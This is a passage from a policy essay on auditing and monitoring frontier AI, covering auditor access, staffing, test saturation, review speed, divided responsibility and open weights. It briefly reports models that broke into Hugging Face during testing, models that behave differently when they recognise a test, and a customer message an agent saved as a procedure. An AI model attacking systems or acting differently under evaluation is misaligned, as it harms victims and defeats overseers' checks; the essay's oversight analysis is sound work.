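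The FRONTIER Act offers the best remedy so far, giving different readers different versions. For the largest developers, a licensed auditor would see unredacted material, report any serious limit on its access, and send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could no longer control what the government learns. The developer could redact what it publishes, but would have to give reasons. The public would still have to trust the government, which has kept its own framework for vetting models secret.

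Protecting users' privacy requires a different solution. The refund agent's logs contain customers' addresses and complaints, but an auditor mostly needs totals, such as refunds per week. The shop could run the auditor's queries on its own computers and hand over the totals, along with 50 conversations with the names removed. The auditor should choose which conversations. This would work less well for a hospital, where a rare illness can identify a patient without a name, so the auditor might have to read those records on site.

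Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. OpenAI had full access to the models that attacked Hugging Face, but Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* notes that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

### Too few auditors

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but Bramwell (2026) observes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not exist. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that a Massachusetts bill would require both a yearly compliance audit and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months.

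If each evaluation takes six people eleven weeks, three a year at each of five developers would take roughly 990 person-weeks, or about 22 people working 45 weeks a year. These assumptions are based on METR, which was to have six staff receive employee-like access in October and whose work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. If that meant 20 people per team, the total would be about 73. Neither number is large for such a rich industry, so the difficulty is finding people with the right skills who don't already work for the developers.

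Computing costs money too. After the Hugging Face attack, METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on access to models, or about $300 a transcript. METR also had to ask OpenAI, the company it was investigating, to raise its usage limits. AI makes this kind of work possible, but the investigators were unsure how far to trust its findings. Auditors can partly check an AI's reliability by planting known incidents in the logs and counting how many it finds.

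Public institutes are small by comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, its parent agency. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. At METR's scale, $11 million would pay for the computing in about 27 investigations, with nothing left for salaries. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that the centre also had no permanent legal standing in May. It had just lost a director after four days.

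In early 2025, Voss, a member of the European Parliament, put the staff of the EU's AI Office at about 85. The office now has more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

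Shortages hurt monitoring more than approval because monitoring never ends, and they also make independence harder. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. He found overlapping boards, former industry staff and a lot of funding from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Overlaps are hard to avoid in such a small field, and they don't show that any finding is wrong. METR, for example, published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. Still, a regime that depends on a few connected organisations has little protection against a blind spot they share.

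The conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors is easier to fix. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top grades. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic itself supports licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient auditor. In the simplest version, developers would pay into a fund and the regulator would assign the auditors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, since insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly. But as Lorica notes, insurers have little past data for setting prices.

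Neither arrangement creates auditors quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the first auditor with spare capacity got its licence. This avoids requiring audits that nobody can do, but if no auditor qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Two members of Congress told Irwin that they were working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing in the meantime. That is more sensible, if Congress also pays for the staff.

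### Tests that wear out

A test stops being useful once every model does well on it, which is mainly a problem for one-time approval. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in The Next Web (2026), describes tests meant to last for years that are "saturated in months". The security company Armadin told Axios that its agents, with extra training and human expertise, had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). A high score may also mean that the developer trained its model on the questions. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may show only how they behave during tests.

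The obvious remedy is to keep tests private and replace them regularly, but hard questions are expensive. One evaluation company was asked to build a hacking test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Axios reports that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the buyer would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, up to about a fifth of CAISI's $11 million. The test might also soon be outdated, because a responsible tester would want the flaws repaired.

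Several regulators could share the cost of such a test and use it only for the few abilities that could cause a disaster. For ordinary behaviour, cases from real use are cheaper and stay relevant. For example, the shop can use this month's complaints to write next month's test emails.

### Reviews slower than releases

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on each of the largest developers at least every six months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about four months after the broad launch of GPT-5.6, so a model could be released and replaced between two reports.

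Longer reviews would delay safety fixes as well as new products. It would be better to start reviews earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a badly behaved model can already do harm then. Evaluators who have followed a model for months need less time at the end. But they also get to know its developers, which can weaken their independence. Edwards calls embedding auditors among a company's staff a recipe for "cultural capture", and Chiodo expects them to make friends they would rather not criticise. Regularly moving auditors between companies would help, though they would need time to learn each new company's systems.

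Lorica thinks short delays to complete safety testing are a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals requiring three to nine months of public use before a model may do internal research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with a laboratory's own tools.

### When several parties can change the system

Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's address to another customer. The supplier updated the language model last week, a shop engineer connected a new email tool on Monday, and a customer wrote a message that the agent saved as a procedure. Each change may have been harmless alone. The supplier has the model's records and the shop has the agent's notes, so neither can reconstruct what happened without the other.

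Divided responsibility mostly harms monitoring, but it also weakens approval, because whoever certifies one part can't vouch for the combination. Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them alone can ensure that an agent is safe. The EU's rules give few duties to most of those who modify AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then their duties cover only the modification.

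One party should therefore be responsible for the whole system, and the deployer is usually the best choice because it decides what to connect. The deployer then needs certain rights, including notice before the supplier changes the model, time to keep using the old version, and access to the supplier's records after an incident. A hospital group might get these in a contract, but a small shop has no bargaining power over a frontier developer, so the law would have to require them. If the deployer could not have prevented a fault, the party that could have should pay for it.

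### The case for existing sector laws

One way to avoid many of these problems is to have no special law for AI. Lorica would by default leave AI applications to the laws of each sector, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan tells regulators to explore using evaluations when applying existing law, according to Claims Journal (2026). This approach has considerable advantages. A medical regulator understands the harm of a missed cancer and can judge software that reads scans without deciding what counts as a frontier model. Most of the best-developed rules for systems that change, such as change control plans, grew out of medical device law.

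But sector laws apply only once there is a product. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still internal to OpenAI, and no sector regulator was responsible for them. A general-purpose model also serves hospitals, banks and shops at once, so one faulty update could affect all of them while each regulator saw only a few odd cases. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but he accepts part of this argument and supports security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents with internal models, and real access for independent evaluators. Sector law can handle the scan reader and most of what the shop does, but not the development of the models they are built on.

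### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The European Commission can order a recall, but it can't retrieve the copies. The developer can't monitor how they are used or roll them back, so oversight depends almost entirely on the decision to release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

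The EU's exemption for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The American framework, by contrast, reportedly leaves open-weight models out for now. The FRONTIER Act would treat publishing weights as a substantial modification, which would at least require the developer to report its risk assessment by the time of release.

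The most useful test before release is to deliberately retrain the model for harm and see how dangerous it becomes, because someone else will probably try. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove afterwards. Neither measure covers tools that people invent later, so the delay before downloadable models catch up with closed ones matters. If a closed model can find flaws in hospital software today, hospitals may have between three months and a year to repair them before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. Three months is very little time, and hospitals can use it only if the closed model's developer shares the flaws it has found.

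Open weights have one advantage for oversight. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep the approved version for as long as it likes, because no supplier can change or withdraw it.

### Different rules and the fear of falling behind

A developer that sells worldwide faces EU law, several American state laws and an unpublished federal framework. These differences complicate approval and scatter the evidence from monitoring. The more serious obstacle is that governments may weaken both approval and monitoring because they fear a competitor will not adopt similar rules.

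How much a review reduces a country's lead in AI depends on when it happens. Suppose the country's developers are six months ahead, and every public release must wait for a 30-day review. Their lead shrinks to five months and stays there, because every release is late by the same 30 days. But if each model must pass its review before it can help build the next, the delays add up, and the lead is gone after six generations. Testing during training would avoid much of that delay. Fear of falling behind is therefore a weak argument against a short review before public release, but a stronger one against long reviews between generations.

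For the second kind, countries need some assurance about one another. Khanna's bill calls for the administration to seek enforceable agreements and to use export controls to deter China and others from building dangerous AI. According to Whitesides' office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests ways to check claims about frontier models confidentially, so that a country could show what it was doing without revealing its technology. Such checks would have to work on training runs that are easy to hide, so they are a poor basis for quick agreement.

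Governments can start with easier steps. Bengio and colleagues' report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese companies. Its priorities include sharing reports of serious hacking incidents involving AI. Regulators could also accept one another's test results. Neither step would slow any country down, and both would spare scarce auditors duplicate work.

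### Obstacles and remedies

Access and staff should come first, because most of the other remedies depend on them.

| Obstacle | Effect | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague definitions | Developers can avoid approval | List specific acts, and measure changes on fixed tests |
| Secrecy and privacy | Weakens approval and monitoring | Full access for auditors and government, redacted reports for the public |
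| Too few auditors | Weakens both, monitoring most | Pooled funding, with auditors assigned by the regulator |
| Ageing tests | Approval rests on weak evidence | Private tests that regulators share and replace |
| Slow reviews | Approval comes late or gets rushed | Outside testing from training onwards |
| Split responsibility | Nobody can monitor the whole system | One responsible party, with rights to notice and records |
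| Open weights | No monitoring by the developer and no recall | Worst-case tests before release, and early repair of known weaknesses |
| Competing countries | Pressure to weaken both | Shared incident reports and test results |
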